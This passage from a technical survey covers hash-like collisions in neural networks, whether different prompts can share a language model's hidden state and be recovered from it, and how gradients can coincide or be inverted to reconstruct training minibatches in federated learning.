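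The activation in the earlier work is a square wave, which switches between $+1$ and $-1$ at regular intervals of length $\delta$ (here $\delta$ is not the difference between inputs). It never settles to a constant value, so the attacker has no flat region to aim for. In the limit of very fast switching, each of the roughly $2^{2n}$ pairs of unrelated inputs agrees on all outputs with probability $2^{-\alpha n}$, so such collisions exist up to density 2. With groups of five collisions, the formula for the overlap gap gives a threshold of about 0.77. Between these two densities, exponentially many pairs of unrelated inputs collide, but the researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm finds one.

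Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026, *Physical Review X*) tested message passing on a square wave with $\delta = 0.6$. It stopped finding collisions at a density of about 0.15, while the estimated overlap gap begins near 0.9. This is weak evidence that collisions are hard to find in general. The experiment starts from a random $x$ and looks for a second input that collides with it (the second-preimage task), so it doesn't test an attacker who chooses both inputs. The overlap gap also doesn't explain the failure between 0.15 and 0.9.

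The gap calculation also depends on an assumption about which groups of collisions are most numerous. The journal version confirms this assumption for groups of two and three in the limit of fast switching, and otherwise supports it with exhaustive searches on small systems. The later paper avoids the assumption, but proves only that collisions are hard for online algorithms to find.

Even a proven overlap gap would not guarantee hardness. Benedetti and colleagues mention that systems of linear equations can have similarly disconnected solutions, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. They compare their proposal with Ajtai's function, which computes $Ax$ modulo a whole number $q$. For suitable parameters, finding collisions in it for a random matrix $A$ is provably as hard as solving the worst cases of a lattice problem. They offer no such proof for the square wave.

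### How far this is from trained networks

The activations that seem to resist attack switch back and forth, unlike commonly used ones such as ReLU and sigmoid. Of the models, the sign function is the closest to a deployed system and also resembles the last step of NeuralHash, but it is the one that message passing breaks.

ReLU does no better in this model at low density. No two binary inputs have equal pre-activations in any unit of a Gaussian layer, so two inputs can have the same ReLU activations only if both turn every unit off. Reversing all the bits that the online algorithm chooses makes every pre-activation negative, so the algorithm can be used to find such pairs.

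After training, the weights are also no longer independent Gaussians, so neither the attacks nor the lower bound automatically applies. Images have many possible values per pixel instead of two, which gives the attacker more freedom. The hardness results concern exact equality of binary outputs, but an attacker on an image classifier often needs only activations that nearly match, which gradient descent can find. Benedetti and colleagues leave open whether more complex architectures have an overlap gap.

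## Whether two prompts can share a hidden state in a language model

A layer that is too narrow always has collisions if its inputs can be any real numbers, but not necessarily if they come from text, as they do in a language model.

Before the model runs, a tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding, and passes these vectors through a chain of layers. Most language models are decoder-only transformers, whose layers work in two steps. Attention gives each position a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, and then a small network processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector at that position. A hidden state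 is the vector at one position after a given layer.

Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, so the model predicts the next token from the state at that position. Write $r(s)$ for this state after the final layer, where $s$ is the prompt. The next-token logits are

$$U\,\mathrm{LN}(r(s)),$$

where LN, or layer normalisation, shifts and rescales the state, and the matrix $U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Two prompts $s \neq s'$ collide at the last position if $r(s) = r(s')$.

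Two prompts can have the same hidden state at the last position in layer 5 but different ones in layer 6, because attention in layer 6 also uses the earlier positions, where the prompts' states may differ. The rule that inputs that collide at one layer also collide at every later layer requires the layer's activations to match at every position.

### Finitely many prompts

Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees collisions in narrow layers with real-valued inputs, doesn't apply to prompts because they are discrete. With a vocabulary $V$ and at most $K$ tokens per prompt, there are $|V| + |V|^2 + \dots + |V|^K$ prompts, a huge but finite number. Even a single real coordinate can take more distinct values than that, so no two prompts have to share a hidden state.

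Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that in practice no two prompts share a hidden state. A function can be injective on a finite set of numbers without being injective on all numbers. Squaring, for example, sends both $2$ and $-2$ to $4$, but it sends $1$, $2$ and $-3$ to different numbers. The claim can therefore hold even though activation functions and normalisation are plainly not injective. A blog post with the same title gives their non-injectivity as the reason for the immediate reaction "this is nonsense". *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly states that language models are not invertible for arbitrary input vectors, but are if the inputs must be language.

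On a real computer, the number of possible hidden states is also finite, so the pigeonhole principle applies again. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. A token carries about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and the model accepts prompts far longer than that. Some of these prompts must therefore share exactly the same state, though nearly all of them are gibberish and the counting argument doesn't identify a colliding pair. The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues applies to a model that computes with exact real numbers.

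### Why random weights avoid collisions

Fix two different prompts and consider how far apart their last states are as a function of the weights:

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

The proof depends on $h$ being real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, as are sums, products and compositions of analytic functions, and quotients whose denominator is never zero. A transformer with a smooth activation function consists entirely of such operations.

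An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning one with no volume. For example, $\theta_1^2 - \theta_2^2$ is zero on two lines in the plane, and a randomly drawn point has zero probability of landing on either. ReLU lacks this property, since $\max(\theta, 0)$ is zero on half of the number line but positive on the other half.

For each pair of prompts, it is therefore enough to find a single setting of the weights that separates them. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one in two cases:

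- If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, set the weights of all layers to zero. The last state is then the token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and one can choose these to differ.
- If the prompts have the same length and last token, find the first position where they differ. Set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that position and copies information about its token.

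As written, the second construction fails if the differing token in the second prompt is the same as the last token, because both differing tokens then get the same embedding. Swapping the two prompts fixes this. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that make at least one pair collide form a set of measure zero, and random initial weights avoid it with probability one.

The probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of gradient steps with a learning rate $\eta$ between 0 and 1. A step $\theta \mapsto \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ could move the weights into this set with positive probability only by flattening a region with volume into one without volume. It can do that only where the determinant of its derivative, $I - \eta\nabla^2\mathcal{L}$, is zero. This determinant is also analytic, so if it is nonzero at one point, the points where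 it is zero have no volume. At $\theta = 0$, the eigenvalues of the derivative are $1$ and $1 \pm \eta\|w\|$, where $w$ is the difference between the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the correct next-token distribution. The length of $w$ is less than 1, so none of these eigenvalues is zero.

### What the theorem assumes

The conference version of the paper, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), gives the complete proof. The table compares its assumptions with common practice.

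| Assumption | Common practice |
|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, sometimes fewer bits |
| Analytic activation function, such as GELU or tanh | Usually true of recent language models, false for ReLU |
| A learned vector for each position | True of GPT-2, but many newer models encode positions by rotation |
| Random initial weights whose joint distribution has a density | Many weights start at random, but biases often start at exactly 0 and normalisation scales at exactly 1 |
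| A finite number of plain gradient descent steps, with learning rates between 0 and 1 and any choice of minibatches | Usually Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of gradients, often with a cap on gradient size |
| Finite vocabulary and prompt length, embeddings of at least 4 dimensions, at least one attention head per layer | True |

Without the assumption about positions, some prompts collide for all model weights. Rotary encodings, which Llama uses, affect how strongly one position attends to another but not the information it receives. If a prompt repeats one token, with no special start token before it, every position begins with the same vector. Attention weights sum to one, so the weighted average of these identical vectors is the same vector. All positions therefore stay identical through every layer, and the last state is the same however many times the token repeats.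 A start token removes this guaranteed collision, and many models add one to every prompt. A proof for rotary models would need to require a start token, or something equivalent, and to find new separating weights.

The theorem also leaves a gap when some weights start at exactly 0 or 1. The initial weights then lie in a set of measure zero, and the theorem doesn't rule out collisions throughout that set. One could probably repair the proof by varying only the random weights, but the separating examples would then have to use the same fixed values.

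Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to the last state at every layer. For each layer, either some prompts collide whatever the weights are, or almost all weights separate all prompts. He also argues that the result covers Adam if one treats its running averages as additional variables. But these averages normally start at exactly zero, so the joint starting distribution of weights and averages has no density. His result excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, and he calls injectivity under such training an open problem.

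Even where the theorem applies, someone who can edit the weights can create a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of assigning two tokens the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other does not change the hidden states.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other text collections and Python code, and compared the last states of all 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance between its states was below $10^{-6}$. They found no collisions at any layer of the models, which included GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the smallest distance between the last states of any two prompts for four other models.

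| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Von Strauss measured similar distances in Llama and Qwen models and found that the states get longer with depth. After he divided by the states' average length, the distances stayed roughly stable from layer to layer, so the increase with depth doesn't mean that later layers separate prompts better.

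In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. They report no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. That is ten times the number of token pairs in Gemma's vocabulary, which suggests that they compared only continuations of the same prompt. By the same count, GPT-2's smaller vocabulary gives about 13 billion pairs. Continuations of the same prompt differ in their last token, whose embedding goes directly into the last state. The harder case is a pair of prompts with the same ending, where the difference can affect the last state only through attention.

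### Recovering the prompt

If different prompts have different states, the state determines the prompt, but we still need a way to find it. Even at 20 tokens, there are too many possible prompts to try them all. SipIt, the algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this search by using the hidden states at all positions of one layer. The state at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens. Once SipIt has recovered the first $t-1$ tokens, it tries candidates for the next one, runs the model on each, and accepts the one whose state matches the observed state at position $t$. A prompt of $T$ tokens takes at most $T|V|$ trials, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

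SipIt uses gradient descent to choose which token to try next. It treats the unknown token's embedding as a vector that can take any value, moves this vector to bring the resulting state closer to the observed one, and then tries the untested token with the nearest embedding. If $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens after the same prefix, SipIt still finds the right token when the observed state contains an error smaller than $\Delta/2$.

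Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, ten of them random sequences, using one graphics processor. SipIt recovered every token and averaged 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token but averaged 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based method for finding prompts, averaged 6,133 seconds and recovered nothing. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SipIt recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens, taking about 112 seconds per prompt on Mistral and 549 on Llama. It tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

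SipIt uses a separate state for every position, and at each one it only has to distinguish prompts that agree up to the current token. These results therefore don't show that anyone can recover a prompt from its last state alone, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that to future work. They conclude that a company that stores hidden states is in effect storing its users' text and should protect it accordingly. The experiments support this for a company that keeps the states of all positions, if the attacker also has the model's weights.

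### Sequences whose states converge

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that different prompts can have arbitrarily close last states. One example is a long sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated. Attention averages over all positions, and if its scores are bounded, the weight of any one position shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the length $n$ grows. One more token therefore changes the average very little. Both sequences end in the same token, so the first layer adds these nearly equal averages to the same vector. The two last states are then nearly equal after that layer, and the same reasoning applies to each later one.

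The theorem requires bounded token vectors and positional information that fades to zero with distance. For any $\epsilon > 0$, the two states are then less than $\epsilon$ apart once the sequence is long enough. Barbero and colleagues show why the condition on positions matters with two sequences whose attention scores are $1,0,1,0,\dots$ and $0,1,0,1,\dots$. The total difference between their attention weights stays at about 0.92 however long the sequences get. Rotary encodings don't have to fade with distance, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to models that use them.

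Barbero and colleagues measured how close the states get in Gemma 7B. They asked the model how many ones a sequence contained, and compared its final states for sequences that differed by a single one. At about 50 digits, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision. The difference also shrank when the digits were varied, but more slowly. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

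Barbero and colleagues also found errors that fit this explanation in Gemini 1.5, a larger model whose internal states they didn't measure. When they asked for the last digit of a long row of ones followed by a zero, the model began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first. They explain this by counting the paths by which a token can influence the last state. An early token can influence it through many intermediate positions, but the last token can do so only through its own. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) also relates the collapse to such bottlenecks and notes that it affects the last token most.

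### Why both results hold

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that two states are not equal, and Barbero and colleagues prove that they are close. A small example satisfies both. Suppose a prompt consists of a start token with value 0 and $n$ ones with value 1, and the last position attends equally to all of them. It computes the average

$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The average for a prompt with $n$ ones is $n/(n+1)$. This is different for every $n$, so no two of these prompts collide in exact arithmetic. But the averages for $n$ and $n+1$ ones differ by only $1/((n+1)(n+2))$. For 50 and 51 ones, they are about 0.9804 and 0.9808. The 16-bit format bf16, which many language models use, can store only multiples of $1/256$ between 0.5 and 1, so both averages round to $251/256$ and the prompts collide exactly. With 32-bit numbers, the averages for neighbouring counts stay distinct up to about 4,000 ones.

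The searches for collisions were unlikely to include pairs of prompts that differ by one repetition in a long run of the same token. Ordinary text rarely contains such runs, and von Strauss compared only prompts of equal length, which excludes these pairs. The search results show that collisions are rare among ordinary texts, which is consistent with the convergence that Barbero and colleagues measured on sequences chosen to produce it.

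### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. The effect on collisions depends on which numbers they round.

Rounding a model's weights, called quantisation, gives a slightly different model, which can still compute its states at higher precision. Nikolaou and colleagues tested three models with 8-bit and 4-bit weights and found no collisions. They say that quantisation more than doubled the smallest distance between last states. Their figures support this for 8-bit weights in all three models, but for 4-bit weights only in Phi-4-mini. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance rose from 1.274 to 2.281 with 4-bit weights. In their main test, the same model without quantisation had a smallest distance of 0.620, about half of 1.274, so a factor of two may have little to do with quantisation.

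Rounding the states can make different ones equal. If the rounded values are $\delta$ apart, each of the $d$ numbers moves by at most $\delta/2$, so the whole state moves by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Let $m$ be the smallest distance between two states before rounding. They remain distinct if neither moves as far as $m/2$, which gives the condition

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt d}.$$

Von Strauss tested whether different prompts produce the same hidden state, using up to 100,000 prompts from film reviews and web text. He ran the models in bf16, saved the last states, and rounded the saved copies to 8 and 4 bits, using one step size per layer, set by the largest entry in any state. No two states were identical at the original precision or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

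Von Strauss reports that the condition held at 8 bits and failed at 4 bits in the layers with collisions. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because he set $m$ to the 1st percentile of the prompts' nearest-neighbour distances, and the smallest distance can be much lower. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary for avoiding collisions, so its failure doesn't predict one. A single very large entry makes the rounding step coarse for all the others, and he notes that finer scaling could reduce the distortion. He rounded only saved copies of the states, so the collisions didn't affect the model's answers. His experiment doesn't test a model that rounds its states while running and passes the rounded values on to later layers.

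### Equal states, equal logits and equal text

As in image classifiers, equal logits don't require equal states. The layer normalisation in GPT-2 subtracts the average of a state's entries before the model computes logits. The states $(1,2,3)$ and $(4,5,6)$ differ by 3 in every entry, so this step makes them identical and they produce the same logits.

Producing the same text is a much weaker condition than sharing a hidden state. If the model always picks the token with the largest logit, "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the French capital" can both produce "Paris" from quite different hidden states. In the counting experiments by Barbero and colleagues, Gemini's most common answer was 100 for sequences of many different lengths, but those sequences may still have had different hidden states. A single prompt can also produce different texts from the same logits if the model samples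 its next token at random.

An exact collision at the last position guarantees equal probabilities only for the next token. Once the model has added that token to both prompts, the new last position attends to all earlier positions. If the hidden states at those positions differ, the continuations can differ from the second token onwards.

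## How different minibatches can give the same gradient

Whether a gradient identifies the minibatch behind it depends mostly on the first layer, because that is where the raw inputs enter the gradient. Let the first layer compute $z = Wx + c$, with $d$ inputs and $d_1$ units. For a single example with loss $\ell$, define the error vector

$$\delta = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}.$$

Its entry $\delta_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the pre-activation of unit $i$ rises. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through $z_i$, and raising it by a small amount raises $z_i$ by $x_j$ times that amount, so its gradient is $\delta_i x_j$. The bias $c_i$ adds directly to $z_i$, so its gradient is $\delta_i$. A minibatch of $b$ examples averages these:

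$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \frac1b \sum_{k=1}^{b} \delta^{(k)} x^{(k)\top}, \qquad \nabla_c \mathcal{L} = \frac1b \sum_{k=1}^{b} \delta^{(k)}.$$

These formulas are for a fully connected layer. In a convolutional layer, each weight acts at many positions of the image, so its gradient is also summed over those positions.

### One example

With a single example, the bias gradient is the error vector $\delta$. Row $i$ of the weight gradient is $\delta_i x$, so a single row with non-zero $\delta_i$ is enough to recover the input $x$, by dividing the row by $\delta_i$. Suppose a layer with three inputs and two units has the bias gradient $(0.5, -1)$ and a weight gradient with rows $(0.5, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, -2, 0)$. Dividing the first row by $0.5$ gives $(1, 2, 0)$, and dividing the second by $-1$ gives the same vector.

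Suliman and colleagues use this to prove (Proposition 1) that in a fully connected network trained with cross-entropy, two single examples with one-hot labels have the same gradient only if they are the same example. (A one-hot label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.) The inputs can take any real values, so the result does not depend on images being discrete.

The label follows from the last layer, where the error vector is the predicted probabilities minus the label. If two examples have the same last-layer gradient, they have the same error and the same activations entering that layer, so they also have the same predictions and therefore the same label. This requires one-hot labels, or at least labels with the same sum. With unrestricted labels, the last-layer error is the prediction times the sum of the label's entries, minus the label. For the prediction $(0.7, 0.3)$, the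 labels $(1, 0)$ and $(1.7, 0.3)$ both give the error $(-0.3, 0.3)$.

The proof concludes from $\delta x^\top = \delta x'^\top$ that $x = x'$, which does not follow if $\delta$ is zero. In a ReLU network, an input that turns off every first-layer unit has $\delta = 0$, so two such inputs with the same label give the same gradient. The proposition holds without exception for logistic regression, which has a single layer, because softmax never outputs a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the error is never zero.

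### Two examples

Different sets of terms can have the same average. We can see this with the earlier linear model without a bias, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, and the same squared loss, but with $w = (1, 0)$. Its gradient for one example is the error $f(x) - y$ times the input.

| Batch | Input | Target | Prediction | Error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| A | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
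| B | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | (2, 3) | 2 | 2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Both batches have the average gradient $(0.5, 0.5)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on either batch moves the weights to $(0.95, -0.05)$. The batches share no inputs, and the model's predictions are 1 and 0 on batch A but 1 and 2 on batch B.

A bias would distinguish these two batches, because its gradient is the average error, which is 1 in A and 0.5 in B. But with two examples, a bias no longer guarantees that the gradient is unique. For example, a third batch could contain $(1,1)$ with target 0 and $(0,0)$ with target $-1$. If the bias is currently zero, both errors are 1, so the bias gradient is 1 and the weight gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$, the same as for batch A.

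### Changes that cancel

Suliman and colleagues construct such collisions for larger networks by adding a vector $p^{(k)}$ to each input $x^{(k)}$ and leaving the labels alone. They impose two conditions:

$$W p^{(k)} = 0 \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{b} \delta^{(k)} p^{(k)\top} = 0.$$

The first condition requires every input change to lie in the kernel of the first weight matrix $W$, so each new input collides with its original at the first layer. The later activations, the errors, and all gradients except that of $W$ therefore stay the same. The second condition makes the changes to the gradient of $W$ cancel across the minibatch.

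In Batch A, for example, the kernel of $w = (1,0)$ consists of the multiples of $(0,1)$, and both errors are 1. Adding $(0,t)$ to the first input and subtracting it from the second gives $(1,t)$ and $(0,1-t)$. The predictions don't change, and the average gradient is still $(0.5, 0.5)$ for every $t$.

The conditions are linear in the entries of the $p^{(k)}$. There are $db$ unknowns, $d_1 b$ equations of the first kind and $d_1 d$ of the second. A system with more unknowns than equations has non-zero solutions, which gives Proposition 2: if

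$$db > d_1(d + b),$$

infinitely many real-valued changes preserve the gradient. For MNIST images, with $d = 784$, and 100 hidden units, the condition first holds at $b = 115$.

Collisions of this kind start earlier, because the equations overlap. Write $D$ for the matrix with the error vectors as its rows. The solutions form a space of dimension

$$(d - \operatorname{rank} W)(b - \operatorname{rank} D),$$

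so a non-zero solution exists exactly when both factors are positive. Neither rank can exceed 100 in the MNIST example, which means that 101 images are enough. Batch A doesn't meet the condition of Proposition 2 either, since $db$ and $d_1(d+b)$ both equal 4, yet it has a whole line of solutions.

In one demonstration, Suliman and colleagues changed a minibatch of 32 MNIST digits for a network with 8 hidden units. After the training step, the weights matched those from the original minibatch to within about $10^{-7}$, which is comparable to rounding error. It helps that the network is unusually narrow. With at most 8 independent error vectors, the formula gives a solution space of at least $776 \times 24 = 18{,}624$ dimensions.

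If the first layer has at least as many units as inputs, its kernel may contain only zero, in which case the method finds no collisions. Collisions still exist for large enough minibatches. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the gradient changes continuously with the inputs. By Brouwer's theorem, two different minibatches must then have the same gradient once a minibatch contains more input values than the network has weights and biases. With 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and ten classes, there are 795,010 weights and biases, so 1,015 images are enough. The theorem applies even to arbitrarily small changes to a minibatch of distinct images, so the colliding pair is not just the same images in a different order. The theorem only guarantees that some pair exists, whereas Proposition 2 provides a partner for any given minibatch.

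A third proposition covers networks with a single layer and no biases, and lets the labels change too. Write $G$ for the gradient, arranged with one row per input and one column per class. Suliman and colleagues show that if $b$ is larger than the rank of $G$, infinitely many other minibatches have the same gradient. To construct one, they first choose the errors they want, with each example's errors adding up to zero, as softmax requires. They then solve the linear system

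$$X'D = bG$$

for the inputs, which are the columns of $X'$. Finally, they compute the network's predictions on these inputs and set each label to the prediction minus the chosen error.

The proof requires only that $D$ have the same rank as $G$, which is not always enough. If every row of $G$ is a multiple of $(1,-1,0)$ and every row of $D$ is a multiple of $(0,1,-1)$, the system has no solution. Choosing $D$ so that its rows span those of $G$ fixes the proof.

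### Valid pixels and one-hot labels

None of these constructions guarantees a usable training set. Image pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and labels are one-hot, but solutions to the linear systems can contain arbitrary real numbers. The space of solutions is huge, and a forger has to find one whose pixels and labels all have allowed values.

Labels make this harder still in the third construction. If a label is one-hot, the errors must equal the network's predictions minus that label. But the predictions depend on the inputs, which the method computes only after choosing the errors. Getting valid labels would require solving for the errors and inputs together, and softmax makes those equations nonlinear.

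Suliman and colleagues tried exhaustive search on four-pixel images from three classes. They allowed between two and six values per pixel and up to five images per minibatch, and tested logistic regression and a network with ten hidden units. For each setting, they drew one minibatch and compared its gradient with the gradients of all the others. They completed 14 of the 25 settings, the largest with 7.6 million minibatches, and found no match. The other settings had too many minibatches to search. Because each search compared only one minibatch with the rest, the result doesn't rule out collisions between other pairs.

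Such pairs exist for logistic regression, and anyone free to choose both minibatches can build one. The labels affect the gradient only through the sum and the number of the images in each class. Swapping the right halves of two images gives two new images with the same pixel-by-pixel sum as the originals. In one minibatch, the originals are labeled "cat" and the swapped images "dog", and in the other the labels are reversed. Every pixel is valid, every label is one-hot, and the two gradients are mathematically equal whatever the weights are. With two-pixel images, for example, the originals could be $(0,0)$ and $(255,255)$ and the swapped images $(0,255)$ and $(255,0)$, and both pairs add up to $(255,255)$.

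This trick can't remove a photograph from a training record, because both minibatches contain the same four images. It also fails in networks with hidden layers, where the activations of the swapped images generally don't add up to those of the originals. Finding a second preimage, a different valid minibatch with the same gradient as one actually used in training, is difficult. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, but they have no proof, and their searches are too small to provide much evidence about real images. An approximate match may also be enough for a forger, although in their measurements the errors of existing forging methods were usually far larger than rounding would explain.

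### Recovering the minibatch from its gradient

Another way to find out how often gradients are unique is to try to recover the data that produced them, which is called gradient inversion. In federated learning, people's devices compute gradients on their own data and send only the gradients to a central server, which can attempt this recovery. Early attacks started with random images and adjusted them until their gradient resembled the observed one, which gave approximate reconstructions.

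Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, were the first to recover whole minibatches of more than one example exactly from a server that follows the rules and only looks at the gradients. Their attack starts from the first-layer formula. If $b$ is no larger than $d$ or $d_1$, and the inputs and the error vectors are each linearly independent, the weight gradient has rank $b$. The attacker can then factor it as

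$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L} = LR = (LQ)(Q^{-1}R),$$

where $L$ has $b$ columns, $R$ has $b$ rows and $Q$ is any invertible $b \times b$ matrix. For exactly one $Q$, the columns of $LQ$ are the true error vectors (divided by $b$) and the rows of $Q^{-1}R$ are the true inputs. All other choices of $Q$ give the same product, so factoring the matrix can't determine the inputs.

ReLU provides the missing information. An inactive unit has zero error, so about half the entries of the true $LQ$ are zero at the start of training. A wrong $Q$ mixes the error vectors and makes most of these entries nonzero. With two images, for example, a unit that is active for only one of them has a gradient row that is a multiple of that image, and dividing the row by the unit's bias gradient gives the image itself.

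For larger minibatches, the attack picks $b - 1$ rows of $L$ at random and computes the vector $q$ that they map to zero. If the units for those rows are all inactive for the same example, $q$ is a multiple of that example's column of $Q$, and $Lq$ has many zeros. The bias gradient then determines the scale of $q$. To check the result, the attack runs the reconstructed images through the layer and tests whether the inactive units are the ones with zero error. Recovering 16 images takes about 180,000 random picks, and each additional image roughly doubles that number.

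The attack recovered 99% of minibatches of 20 images, including ImageNet photographs of 720 by 720 pixels. With 200 units per layer, the rate fell to 63% at 24 images, because more minibatches needed over two billion picks, the most that Dimitrov and colleagues allowed. With 2,000 units, it still recovered every minibatch. The limit of about 25 images therefore came from computing time and isn't evidence that other minibatches had the same gradient.

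*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random picks with an optimisation that searches directly for vectors $q$ that make $Lq$ sparse. The table shows the share of 100 CIFAR-10 minibatches that this attack recovered almost exactly.

| Units per layer | Smallest batch tested | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 images: 95% | 25 images: 77% | 30 images: 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 images: 100% | 100 images: 41% | 150 images: 0% |
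| 4,000 | 100 images: 100% | 150 images: 100% | 210 images: 7% |

A different optimiser raised the last figure to 77%, so at least that failure was due to the search. For each width, recovery fails above a certain batch size, and this limit grows slightly more slowly than the width.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) first recovers isolated examples, then subtracts their contribution from the gradient, which isolates more examples. It reports recovering 94% to 100% of the images in minibatches of up to 128. It compares this with a limit of about 65 images for *SPEAR++* at a width of 1,000, but omits the 41% success rate of *SPEAR++* at 100 images.

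Exact recovery is good evidence that the gradient determined the minibatch. If many minibatches had the same gradient, an attack that used no prior knowledge of the data would usually return a wrong one. Dimitrov and colleagues used no knowledge of what images look like. Even with noise about as large as a typical entry of the gradient, *SPEAR++* produced good reconstructions for 75% of minibatches of 20 images, so visibly different minibatches must usually have gradients that differ by more than this noise.

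These results don't contradict the collisions of Suliman and colleagues, because the two concern different batch sizes. Proposition 2 applies only when there are more examples than linearly independent error vectors, while inversion works when there are far fewer examples than units. At a width of 1,000, even the failed attempts with 150 images used batches well below the size at which changes that cancel usually become possible.

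When the weight gradient has rank $b$, the formula implies that its rows span the same space as the $b$ inputs. Every input in another minibatch of the same size with the same gradient must therefore be a weighted sum of the original inputs. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) adds that each row of the weight gradient, divided by its entry in the bias gradient, is a combination of the inputs with weights that sum to one. The same must hold for the forged inputs. For example, a forger could use $1.3x^{(1)} - 0.3x^{(2)}$ but not an unrelated photograph, however much computing power is available.

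### Where inversion fails

The exact attacks described so far need a fully connected layer with ReLU. *TIGER* (2026) notes that this limits their direct use on standard transformers. DAGER, an attack on language models, instead tests which tokens fit the gradient. It can do this because there are only finitely many tokens, but its tests are sensitive to small numerical errors. For images, *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) uses constraints from convolutional layers. In one example for each of four batch sizes, it recovered 8 of 8 images, 15 of 16, 24 of 32 and 32 of 48.

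Bouros and Liavas designed their attack to work without ReLU. It adjusts trial images to match the gradient while keeping each layer's inputs close to the combinations that the gradient allows. On CIFAR-10 with leaky ReLU, one version had LPIPS scores (lower is better) of 0.087 for 32 images, 0.139 for 64, 0.481 for 128 and 0.581 for 256. Matching the gradient alone gave 0.252, 0.481, 0.574 and 0.599. Since the recovered images are still recognisable in small minibatches, the gradient is evidently enough to identify them even without the zeros that ReLU produces, though finding them exactly is harder.

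An optimisation can stop before it reaches the observed gradient, so poor reconstructions at 256 images are not evidence of gradient collisions. In smaller minibatches, the attack sometimes returned the same image twice and missed another. For 16 images and a ReLU network, setting the attack to reconstruct 32 images improved the score from 0.161 to 0.034, counting only the best 16 results. The missing images could therefore be recovered from the gradient.

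### How distinctive one example's gradient is

Even when a minibatch has a unique gradient, some of its examples may be easier to replace than others. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Quantifying Information Disclosure During Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose a score for this. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of example $j$ at some training step. Its gradient uniqueness is

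$$\mathrm{GNQ}_j = g_j^\top S^{+} g_j, \qquad S = \sum_{k \neq j} g_k g_k^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all other examples in the dataset and $S^+$ is the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if there is one. Geometrically, the other gradients define an ellipse, and the score is high if $g_j$ lies far outside it.

If $g_j$ is a combination $\sum_k a_k g_k$ of the other gradients, the score is the smallest possible value of $\sum_k a_k^2$. For example, if the other gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, then $(0.5, 0.5)$ scores 0.5, while $(3, 0)$ scores 9 because reproducing it takes three times the first gradient. An example with exactly the same gradient as another scores at most 1. A low score doesn't imply a gradient collision, because a minibatch counts each of its examples once and can't include a fraction of one.

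Abdelghafar and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much an attacker can learn from the final weights about whether an example was in the training set. The bound holds for any attack and rises with the example's total score over all training steps.

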